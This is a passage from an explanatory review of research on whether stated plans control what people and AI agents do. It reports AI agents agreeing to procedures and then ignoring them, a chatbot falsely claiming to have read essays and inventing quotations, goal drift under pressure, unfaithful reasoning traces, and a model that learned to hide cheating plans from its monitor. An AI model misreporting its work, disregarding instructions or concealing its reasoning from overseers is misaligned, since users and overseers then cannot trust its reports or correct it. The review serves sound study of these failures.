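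The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that many sceptics would still be dissatisfied. Their real worry may be that intentions have earlier causes in the brain, so the "causal buck" never stops with the person. But a cause can have causes of its own. A thermostat controls a room's temperature even though someone else set it. Similarly, the woman's plan can control her drive even though her upbringing and brain chemistry explain why she made it.

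### Whether the plans controlled the actions or only influenced them

In the coupon experiment, planning how to collect the coupon raised the proportion of people who did so from 50 to 80 per cent. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, about half of the planners would probably have collected it anyway, and planning made the difference for at least 30 in 100. But the averages don't show how. Planning may have settled the matter for those people, as Bratman's theory implies. Or it may have added a little weight in favour of collecting the coupon, which was enough for people who were already nearly ready to do so. An extra desire or a five-pound reward would have had the same effect.

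The women examined themselves when and where they had planned to, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because they had chosen times and places that suited them and might have picked the same ones on the day. To test whether an action depends on a plan's content, researchers have to assign that content themselves. Veronika Brandstätter and her colleagues came close to this in 2001. Their participants had to press a button whenever a number appeared on a screen, and some also planned to press especially fast if the number was 3. Those who made this plan responded faster to 3 even when busy with another task.

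Such precise effects look more like control than a general increase in motivation does, because the plan changes one response and leaves the others mostly unchanged. But Bieleke et al. (2018), in *More than planned*, found that plans also made the planned response easier in situations similar enough to the one specified. This helped when the response suited the new situation and interfered when a different response was needed. A man who plans to turn left at the church may start to turn left at a similar church a mile too early, so his plan strongly affects his conduct even though he isn't doing what he planned.

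Such a response also lacks much of what Bratman means by commitment. It may need no further reasoning, whereas an intention in his sense should lead a person to look for means, rule out conflicting options and reconsider when something important changes. A defender of the desire-belief view can also explain the response. Sinhababu already says that someone who intends to act will begin as soon as she believes the right situation has arisen, without thinking further about what to do. He would have more difficulty if planning made people act more often without making them want the goal more. Webb and Sheeran reported in 2008 that implementation intentions do little to strengthen people's goals or their confidence, which counts somewhat against treating a plan as an extra desire. But the result would be the same if a plan only reminded people of a desire at the right moment.

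In Peter Carruthers's account, a plan both controls and influences conduct. He argues in *The Will*, a summary of part of his 2025 book *Explaining Our Actions*, that an intention can arouse desires, although it is not itself a feeling or desire. A student who remembers that she meant to study may want to be the kind of person who sticks to her plans, and may feel bad about an option that would get in the way. Her active intention also directs her attention towards her textbook and suppresses competing plans, such as playing a video game. This suppression gives studying an advantage over the game, roughly as Bratman's theory would lead us to expect. How well the suppression works depends on her age, how stressed she is and how she slept, so a plan that controls her conduct on most days may still fail after a bad night.

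A more direct test would vary the temptation as well as the plan. Researchers could ask some gym members to plan a visit for Thursday at six, then offer planners and non-planners different sums to do something else at that hour. If a plan is just one more consideration, each increase in the offer should make planners somewhat less likely to go, as it does non-planners, though planners would start out more likely to go. If a plan controls conduct, small offers should make hardly any difference to planners, because they don't reconsider. Once an offer is large enough to make a planner reconsider, she should become about as likely to skip the gym as a non-planner. That sum will differ from person to person, so a group average would hide the change, and the researchers would have to make repeated offers to the same people over many weeks.

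## How often AI agents do what their plans say

A coding agent may write that it will reproduce a bug, fix it and run the tests, and then do all three. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent has intentions, but researchers can still count how often agents' actions match a written plan or instruction. Several groups have done so since 2025. Most of them have studied plans and instructions that people gave to the agents, not plans the agents wrote themselves.

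### Whether language models have intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) regard coding agents as striking new evidence on this question. These agents break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a fix fails. They often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it. This evidence matters most for interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is happening inside it. An interpretationist could say that a coding agent believes a date function is broken, wants to satisfy the user, and intends to fix the function next.

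Several things complicate this picture. The user sets the agent's goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Training, the developer's instructions and the user's request may also leave an agent with competing tendencies. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. If an agent plans to repair one function when the user writes "fix this", but to rewrite the whole file when the user writes "please fix this", it is hard to see either plan as a means to a goal the agent steadily pursues.

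One possible reply is that each session produces a different agent. On this view, an agent playing chess on Tuesday wants to win and doesn't share Monday's agent's goal of writing poetry. If so, a stated plan may be good evidence of what an agent will do for the rest of the session, but poor evidence of what the same model will do in a later one. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behaviour, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. Models could then still have goals, but their stated plans would be less trustworthy, since a model might write whichever plan the user would like best. They conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether language models have intentions.

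Stone and Stojnić (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Like Bratman, they hold that an intention restricts later deliberation, so a committed agent may pass over the best available option. Developers train chatbots to write text that scores highly with a reward model, which estimates how much human raters would like it. Stone and Stojnić argue that a system that makes nearly optimal choices by this measure may not be committed to any particular outcome.

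This argument is inconclusive because the reward used in training doesn't determine how the trained model makes its choices. A model might score well by writing a plan and sticking to it, much as planning helps people reach their goals when they have little time to think. Finding out whether a model works this way would require studying what it does after writing a plan.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings even if the chatbot has no intentions, so "I will read your essays" is false if the chatbot never reads them. They discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it would judge them "by reading them". It then praised essays it had not opened and quoted lines she had not written. Her case shows that a chatbot may not do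 what it says it will, but not how often this happens.

### How closely coding agents follow a plan they are given

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Its standard instructions include a four-step plan: read the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. The models hadn't written this plan or said that they would follow it, so the study measured something closer to whether models follow instructions than to whether they do what they said they would do.

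The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of their tasks were 497 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the rest came from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues tried eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans that left out a testing step, two that added a step, one that swapped the order of two steps, and the standard plan repeated every five actions.

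A program labelled each action with the step it belonged to. Two of the researchers also labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's. Each run then received three scores between 0 and 1:

- coverage, the share of the plan's steps that the agent took at least once;
- order, the share of the plan's steps that the agent first took in the right relative order;
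- fidelity, which falls when the agent takes kinds of step that aren't in the plan.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

```
plan compliance  =  (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

An agent that reads the code, changes it and then stops has taken two of the plan's four steps, so it scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order. It did nothing outside the plan, so it scores 1 for fidelity. Its overall score is 0.63, although it skipped both testing steps. The overall score is therefore not the percentage of the plan that the agent carried out. An agent that takes all four steps but writes its first test before reading the code scores 0.75 for order and 0.91 overall.

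Each model departed from the standard plan in its own way. Devstral-small consistently took the steps in order but added others. GPT-5 mini also added steps, and usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (a fidelity of 0.99), but often left out steps or took them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan least.

Repeating the plan every five actions raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models. All four models fixed more bugs with these reminders, and average compliance in the runs that fixed the bug ranged from 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.92 for Devstral-small. On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13 per cent lower on average across the eight settings, though that comparison used only 31 tasks.

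It is harder to say whether following the plan helped. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-5 mini complied slightly less in runs that fixed the bug, perhaps because it followed the plan more closely on hard problems and took shortcuts on easy ones, but this difference was not significant either. Because task difficulty can affect both compliance and success, removing the plan is a better test. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it.

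The standard plan hindered some repairs. After repeating the runs with that plan to allow for chance, Liu and colleagues still found bugs that a model fixed only when it had no plan: 16 for Devstral-small, 7 for DeepSeek-R1, and 4 each for the other two. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing the code to try to pass it, without success.

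### What agents do when they have no plan

An adherence rate alone doesn't measure how much a plan influenced an agent, or how much knowing the plan improves a forecast. Suppose a plan tells an agent to run the tests, and it does so in 95 runs out of 100, an adherence rate of 95 per cent. If the agent also runs the tests in 93 runs out of 100 when it has no plan, the plan made a difference in only about two runs. If it runs them in only 20 runs out of 100 without the plan, the plan made a difference in about 75.

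This problem affects the results for Devstral-small. Even with no plan, it usually read the code, reproduced the bug, changed the code and tested the change, so it would have matched the standard plan fairly well whether or not the plan had any effect.

In the setting with two steps swapped, the plan told agents to change the code first and reproduce the bug afterwards, but Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first. In its successful runs, it averaged 0.99 for coverage and 0.75 for order. An agent that takes all four steps in the old order scores exactly 0.75 for order under the new plan. Devstral-small's overall compliance was 0.84, even though it mostly ignored the only change to the plan.

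DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading the code to changing it, both with no plan and with the new plan, which called for this, so its seemingly greater compliance may not have been due to the plan. GPT-5 mini's behavior is better evidence that a plan's content can make a difference. It often ran the software's existing tests even when the plan didn't mention them, but it consistently ran them first when a longer plan listed them as the first step.

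A plan can also have a large effect on an agent that follows it poorly. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet its success rate fell substantially when Liu and colleagues removed it. Without the plan, both DeepSeek models mostly read and changed the code, with little testing. Devstral-small complied much better with the plan, but its success rate fell only a little without it.

When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced it less consistently than when they had no plan at all. They seem to have treated the plan as a fairly complete list of what to do. Both models also fixed notably fewer bugs, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan can do more harm than no plan.

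Some changes to the plan affected conduct without guiding it. When the plan left out the step of reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 tasks, and these runs ended after repeated errors. When the plan only added a summary at the end, the same failure occurred on 413 tasks. Neither plan included instructions to write faulty tool calls. This resembles the case of the man who intended to shake, became nervous because of that intention, and shook from nerves.

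Self-written plans need the same comparison, but this is harder because researchers would have to run the same tasks without letting the agent write a plan first. Scoring is also harder because every plan is different. Liu and colleagues describe work by Jia and others (2025), who used language models to judge whether a web agent's actions matched its own stated plan. Liu and colleagues object that this method is expensive and that its scores may be unstable.

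### Agreeing to a procedure and then ignoring it

Agents sometimes tell a user they will do a task one way and then do it differently. In the preprint *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied this by giving six models a set of 50 files to check. The user wanted the agent to open each file individually, but the agent also had a tool that could process them all at once. Shin compared what the agent said with the log of its tool calls.

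In the condition behind the paper's main result, none of the models opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions, although they agreed to do so at least 90 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and followed the procedure in none. But Shin gives the wording of this condition as "check these files", which doesn't by itself forbid using the batch tool. Compliance was very different for most models when the wording was "do NOT batch read":

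| Model | Compliance with "check these files" | Compliance with "do NOT batch read" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |

If a model says it will open the files one by one and then doesn't, it has failed to follow its stated plan, even if the user phrased the request loosely. But the 0 per cent figure isn't a general rate at which models follow such plans. GPT-4o's failure is the clearest in the table because it used the batch tool every time despite an explicit instruction not to.

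Compliance also varied with the task. When the user asked them to, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97 per cent of the time, but found and masked personal data before analysing a document only 4 per cent of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so the availability of one can't explain the low rate.

Shin attributes this to training, which rewards text that people like. People like to see reasons, so models give them, whereas masking data first does little to make the final answer more attractive. This is plausible, but the missing comparison is a problem here too. If models tend to give reasons anyway, the user's instruction may have had little effect on the 97 per cent figure.

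Shin also offers a proof that a gap between what an agent says and what it does is inevitable when training rewards its text without checking its actions. The argument shows only that such training favors neither following a stated plan nor departing from it. Concluding that the agent will depart from its plan requires a further assumption, such as that doing so takes less work. Developers can also reward agents for what they do with their tools, which the proof doesn't cover.

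The failures were often easy to correct. When Shin took away the tools that allowed shortcuts, average compliance rose from 0 to 75 per cent, though Llama reached only 24 per cent. In another experiment, one message correcting the agent made it comply in all 30 sessions. These models, all released in 2024 or 2025, could usually follow the procedure but didn't do so by default.

It was much harder to tell from an agent's messages whether it had complied. Nine people read only the text from a set of sessions and judged whether the agent had followed the procedure. It had in 15 of the sessions, but the majority judged all 15 wrongly. Language models did better on the same text, but the best was right only 60 per cent of the time. The log of an agent's tool calls is therefore a better guide to how it did a task than its messages are.

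### Remembering to act later

An agent may also have to carry out an instruction long after receiving it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses what to do next. It must also decide whether any of 81 delayed tasks is due. Some tasks depend on the time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00, and others on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The agent sees the clock, its email and certain other information only if it requests it.

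Liu and Gabriel gave each run an F1 score, which penalises both missed tasks and actions taken at the wrong time:

```
F1  =  2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong actions + missed tasks)
```

An agent that does 60 of the 81 tasks on time, misses the other 21 and takes 20 wrong actions scores 120 / (120 + 20 + 21), or about 75 per cent. If wrong actions didn't count, an agent could get a perfect score by attempting every task at every step.

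The eight models averaged 60 per cent when they worked without help. The best of the eight set-ups, which let an agent turn on regular reminders to check for new information, raised the average to 65 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 79 per cent in that set-up. Keeping a written to-do list raised the average to 63 per cent and cut the total number of wrong actions from 199 to 134. With the list, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 64 to 73 per cent, but Mistral Large fell from 75 to 67.

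These tasks already had the form of implementation intentions, which help people partly by making them more likely to notice the cue to act. The agents often failed because they never checked for the cue. In the set-up with optional reminders, they completed 55 per cent of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 10 per cent of those that required checking other hidden information. Checking more often was not enough to ensure success. Several agents working together made 1,661 checks in total, compared with 106 for agents working alone, but their average score was only 45 per cent.

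Agents also had trouble with tasks they heard about on one day and had to do on another. They completed 45 per cent of these when working alone and 50 per cent in the best set-up. Each of the eight models had only seven such tasks, so the improvement amounts to three more tasks out of 56. All the models faced the same simulated week, and small differences between set-ups may be due to chance.

An agent can remember an instruction and still fail to act on it. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that models could retrieve information almost perfectly from about 100,000 tokens of text, but that their ability to act at the right moment without being prompted declined sharply. Asking an agent to repeat its instructions is therefore a poor way to check whether it will carry them out.

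Agents that narrate stories can also fail to keep to a plan. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested models as narrators of interactive stories with certain facts and plot points fixed in advance, while another agent played a character and tried to do as it liked. If the only key was on a guard's belt, for example, the player might claim to have it already. After 20 turns, the best model, GPT-5.2, had avoided contradictions in only 42 per cent of the stories. Because the player was working against the plan, this rate is weak evidence of how a narrator would do with a cooperative player.

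### Whether stated goals change along with conduct

Over a long task, an agent may drift from the goal it started with. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) measured this by having four models manage investments in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Messages from clients and colleagues then urged it towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch.

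Arike and colleagues recorded what share of its budget each agent put into stocks that served its goal, both with and without pressure. The drift score was the share without pressure minus the share under pressure, so an agent that went from 80 per cent to 60 per cent would score 0.2. An agent that invested equally badly in both runs would not count as having drifted.

When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to minimise emissions. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

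In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then return to its original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after switching back, even after 64 rounds. But when it also faced pressure from messages after those 64 rounds, it kept many of the old stocks it should have sold, and its drift score for this failure was 0.72.

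At the end of each of these runs, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was generally following. A separate copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the answer matched the original goal, the competing one, or a mixture. The models that drifted more in their investments also stated a changed goal more often. GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in none of its 240 runs.

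The match was incomplete, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated the original goal even in the runs where it failed to sell the old stocks. The agents also stated their goals after investing, when their input still contained the record of what they had done. They may have inferred their goals from that record, as some psychologists think people infer their intentions from their own behaviour. The result therefore shows that the agents' descriptions broadly fitted their past conduct, but it does not show that the descriptions could have been used to predict it.

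The record of past actions may cause drift. When Arike and colleagues emptied the agent's history before the switch but left its investments in place, drift no longer increased with the time spent pursuing profit. Replacing the past investments in the history with the same amount of meaningless text also produced much less drift in most cases. The researchers think agents tend to continue whatever pattern is in their history, though they consider some of their evidence only suggestive. If they are right, an agent that has followed a plan for fifty steps may continue partly because it is copying those steps, and it may be less able to stop when the plan calls for something new.

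### Whether models can forecast their own choices

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own conduct. They trained models, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3, to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then gave each model the prompt itself and compared its response with its forecast.

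A model might forecast its own behaviour correctly just because that behaviour is easy to predict. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same forecasts. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it was using some information about itself that the second model couldn't learn from those records.

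The researchers found the advantage on simple tasks, such as predicting one feature of a short answer, but not on more complex ones. An agent planning a software repair has a harder prediction to make, because it doesn't yet know what it will find in the files or which of its first attempts will fail.

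## How to test whether an AI system's stated plan controls its actions

An agent's actions can match a plan that had no effect on them. To test for control, a researcher therefore has to change only the plan and see whether the actions change.

### Deleting one line of a plan

The numbers in this example are invented. A coding agent writes a plan that includes the line "Run all the tests before submitting." It runs all the tests before submitting in 90 of 100 trials. In another 100 trials, a researcher restores the agent to the moment just after it wrote the plan, deletes that line, and lets the agent continue.

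Suppose the agent still runs the tests in 85 of these runs. The line seems to have made little difference, perhaps because training has made testing a habit. With 100 runs in each condition, a gap of five could easily be due to chance, and the true effect of deleting the line could plausibly range from a 4-point rise to a 14-point fall. She would need nearly 700 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real five-point fall.

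If the agent runs the tests in only 20 of the 100 runs after the deletion, the rate has fallen by 70 points, give or take about 10, so the deleted line made the difference in roughly 70 runs out of 100.

The agent might have reacted to the editing itself and not to the loss of the instruction. The researcher also tries a rewording that keeps the meaning, such as "Execute the full test suite before submitting." If the agent still runs the tests about 90 times, editing alone doesn't explain the fall to 20. If it runs them only 40 times, much of the fall may be unrelated to the line's meaning. She can also replace the line with a different instruction and see whether the agent follows it.

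| Line in the plan | Runs with all the tests, if the line matters little | Runs with all the tests, if the line controls testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90 | 90 |
| Reworded | 89 | 91 |
| Deleted | 85 | 20 |
| "Run only the date test before submitting" | 84 | 6 |

A result of 85 can be misleading if the agent wrote the same intention in its reasoning trace or a message to the user, or if it writes the line again after the researcher deletes it. She should remove every copy and check the log for new ones. A result of 20 can also mislead, because an agent may read a plan that omits testing as an instruction not to test, so she should also try removing the whole plan. It also helps to check for effects beyond the action that the line names. Liu and colleagues found that removing a step from a coding agent's plan made the agent fix fewer bugs, even if it usually skipped that step.

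### Causal state binding

Jia (2026) developed a more general version of this test in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*. An agent has causal state binding if its action changes when the information that should decide the action changes, and stays the same when only something irrelevant changes.

In the main experiment, a model read about an event and had to reply with one of six codes, which included choosing option A, choosing option B, vetoing the action and deferring it. Jia varied the reasons, memories, earlier commitments and vetoes that bore on the choice. For example, a reason that favoured A might now favour B. Jia fixed the correct reply to each version in advance and kept it out of the model's input. The score for each kind of information is:

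```
score  =  share of relevant changes after which the action is correct
          − share of irrelevant changes after which the action changes
```

An agent that responds correctly to 95 per cent of relevant changes and needlessly to 3 per cent of irrelevant ones scores 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. An agent that never changes its action scores about 0. An agent that picks one of the six codes at random each time is right one time in six and changes needlessly five times in six, so it scores about −0.67. The subtraction prevents an agent from scoring well just by changing its action often.

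Jia scored 57,816 replies about events from seven collections of text. In every collection, an agent with the relevant information scored at least 0.83 higher than one that lacked it and chose more randomly. This gap is unsurprising, since only the first agent had the information it needed, and Jia doesn't base the argument on this result.

The controls on four smaller open-weight models are more informative. Accuracy fell by 0.55 on average when Jia removed the structured information, and by 0.90 when Jia replaced it with information from a different event. A control that picked each action as often as the informed agent did, but without seeing the event's details, was 0.59 less accurate. So the informed agents weren't succeeding just by favouring the most common actions.

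Removing only the decisive item lowered accuracy by just 0.04. When Jia then removed the deciding information more thoroughly from one model's input, its accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.037. Presumably the first deletion had left enough clues elsewhere. A researcher who deletes a line from a plan and finds that the number of runs in which the agent tests falls only from 90 to 85 should consider whether clues to the deleted line remain.

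Jia also gave two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max, only the decisive item, and both chose correctly every time. When Jia gave them the decisive item from another event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 96 per cent of the time and Qwen3-Max 53 per cent. But these items contained the code for the action, so the models only had to follow a short instruction, which is much easier than carrying out a plan over fifty tool calls.

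In a final test, Jia used 300 real bug reports and six models to see whether binding scores helped predict success, defined as naming a file that needed changing within the first three guesses without breaking any constraints. A forecast based on information such as the model's identity and stated confidence ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3 per cent of the time. Adding the binding score raised this to 93.5 per cent. This is some evidence that the score helps predict success outside the artificial task, although the main analysis covered only finding the right file, not fixing the bug.

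The information that determined the agents' actions in these tests mostly came from the experimenter. The tests therefore show how to measure the control that text in an agent's input has over its actions, but not how much control agents' own written plans have. Jia also notes that the results don't show what happens inside the models.

### When the choice settles and what can still change it

A model's decision may be settled before the model writes the words that announce it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the decision is settled. They placed gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model wrote a reasoning trace with a median length of about 1,500 tokens.

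The researchers cut each trace off at up to 80 points, added a fixed phrase that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the final quarter. They counted a decision as settled once the most probable move stopped changing. The median decision settled 49 per cent of the way through its trace.

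In 753 decisions, the researchers also identified a sentence in which the model committed to its move. The forced answer had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, a median of 523 tokens earlier.

Some of this lead comes from how the researchers defined the two events. They counted a sentence as the written commitment only if no later sentence mentioned a different move, so a model that named its choice early and then went over the alternatives would be recorded as committing late. The settling point can also be identified only in hindsight. Even when the forced answer gave one move a probability above 0.9, the model's preference still had a 9 per cent chance of changing.

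Okcu and colleagues then combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The transplanted text redirected the model, giving the move that fitted this text an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the original move. But the early part of the reasoning mostly describes the maze, so the transplant may have misled the model about where it was without transferring a decision.

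Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took a partial trace and added one sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct. The added sentence changed the preferred move in every case where the model's eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence, used as a control like the harmless rewording, changed the preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time.

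Editing the model's activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at about the last twelve tokens of the reasoning, where they could measure fairly well how decided the model was. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the activations at one layer for these tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

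These findings are compatible because the settling point describes what happens when nobody interferes with the trace. If a man decides at noon to take the train and announces it at one, his announcement didn't cause the decision, but a friend could still have changed his mind at half past twelve by telling him the bus was quicker. Similarly, the results are evidence against the final announcement causing the model's move, but text earlier in the trace may still help form its preference.

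The weak effect of the activation edits has other possible explanations. After the edit, the model could still draw on its activations for the maze and hundreds of earlier tokens. The researchers also edited the activations at a place that revealed how decided the model was, but the information about which move it preferred may lie elsewhere. They conclude only that the edits they tried gave them little control.

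The "belief-action gap" in the study's title is a separate measure:

```
gap  =  value of the best move, given what the model seems to believe
        − value of the move it makes
```

The researchers estimated what the model believed by training small programs to read from its activations where it was and whether it had the key. They inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first, even though its position was harder to read after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on information it already had. But the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning, so these figures are rough. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway.

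### Plans that a model doesn't write down

A plan can also form in a model's activations and control its words without being stated in the text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". At the line break between the two, its activations already contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model ended on "habit" much more often and changed the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

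They also added the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the model doesn't always plan ahead or their method misses some of its plans.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence came from a few examples in a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a planned rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines rhyming with each word. They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the model's activations at one token of a new line.

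When their activations were pushed towards a different rhyme, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When its activations were pushed towards rhymes for "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the middle of the line prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. Even without the first line to indicate the rhyme, it chose a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance. The same method worked when models answered questions. Pushing a model towards an answer that begins with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

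These edits may have worked better than those in the maze because Maar and colleagues searched for the layer and position where an edit had the most effect. In Anthropic's couplet, changing the planned word worked only at the line break. So a model may still have an internal plan even if editing one set of its activations has little effect. But a rhyme plan covers only a few words, so we may learn little from it about how an agent organises dozens of tool calls.

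If a model can plan a word without writing the plan down, it may be able to report afterwards what it planned. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's own reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Claude Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. When the researchers added an activation pattern for "bread" at a point before the reply, the model became more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the pattern later, while the model was reading the question, did not have a similar effect.

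The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. But the experiment also shows that the answer can easily be wrong, since the model claimed as its own a word that the researchers had planted and invented a reason for using it. Participants in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment made a similar mistake when they heard "swan" just before the cursor stopped on a swan.

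In another experiment, the researchers added a pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an added pattern, they never reported an injected thought. The researchers warn that the ability is highly unreliable, that they used few prompts, and that such injections never occur in training.

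Some evidence suggests that models predict themselves better than other models can. Song and colleagues argue that this is because models are generally good at predicting similar models, and each model resembles itself most. Researchers shouldn't rely on asking an agent whether it meant to follow its plan.

### How informative reasoning traces remain

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their traces gave other reasons for the choice. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, reworded them and added mistakes to see whether the answers changed. Answers depended on the traces much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models'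 answers depended on them less.

Later models were trained to reason at length before answering, but they still left out causes of their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into their questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the result of such a test depends on where and how the hint reaches the model.

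Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions without hints, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The models sometimes said yes to both and argued plausibly for each answer. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of unfaithfulness in 13 per cent of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it in 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length.

An unfaithful trace may still warn an observer of what an agent will do. If the agent writes "I'll delete the failing test" in its trace, the observer can step in even if the trace omits the agent's reason. Researchers call a trace's usefulness to an observer monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness isn't enough to establish monitorability, or vice versa.

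In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that reasoning traces from most leading models were fairly but not perfectly informative. Observers monitoring the models did better with the traces than with the actions alone, and longer traces were generally more useful. The reinforcement learning then in use had not made the traces much less informative.

Other evidence suggests this could change. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training when its trace revealed plans to cheat. The model learned to hide the plans and went on cheating. Some researchers have also built models that do more of their reasoning in activations instead of text, which would leave observers less to read.

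Some safety experts feared that the architecture of OpenAI's Astra model would make models harder to control, according to a September 2026 Fortune report cited in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). That month, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to track how changes in architecture affect monitorability. The OpenAI study is older than Astra, so its findings may not hold for that model.

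Most faithfulness tests check whether a reasoning trace reveals what caused an answer. A stated plan may control an agent's next ten tool calls even if the stated reason for adopting it is wrong, so the plan's effect on actions must be tested separately.

### A test based on the roles of an intention

Bratman's account of commitment suggests further tests because it describes the roles a settled plan should play between its adoption and the action. The protocol below tests each role with an intervention, using methods like those above. It is a proposed synthesis, not an established test.

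The researcher lets a coding agent write its own plan, then saves the agent's input and files. She starts every later run from this point, so that the only difference is the change she makes. She uses many tasks, because a hundred runs of one task mainly show how the agent handles that task. She first compares runs in which a line of the plan is kept, reworded, deleted or replaced, as in the first example. If neither deleting nor replacing the line affects an action, and no other copy of the line remains, the written line isn't controlling that action, although a plan in the agent's activations might be.

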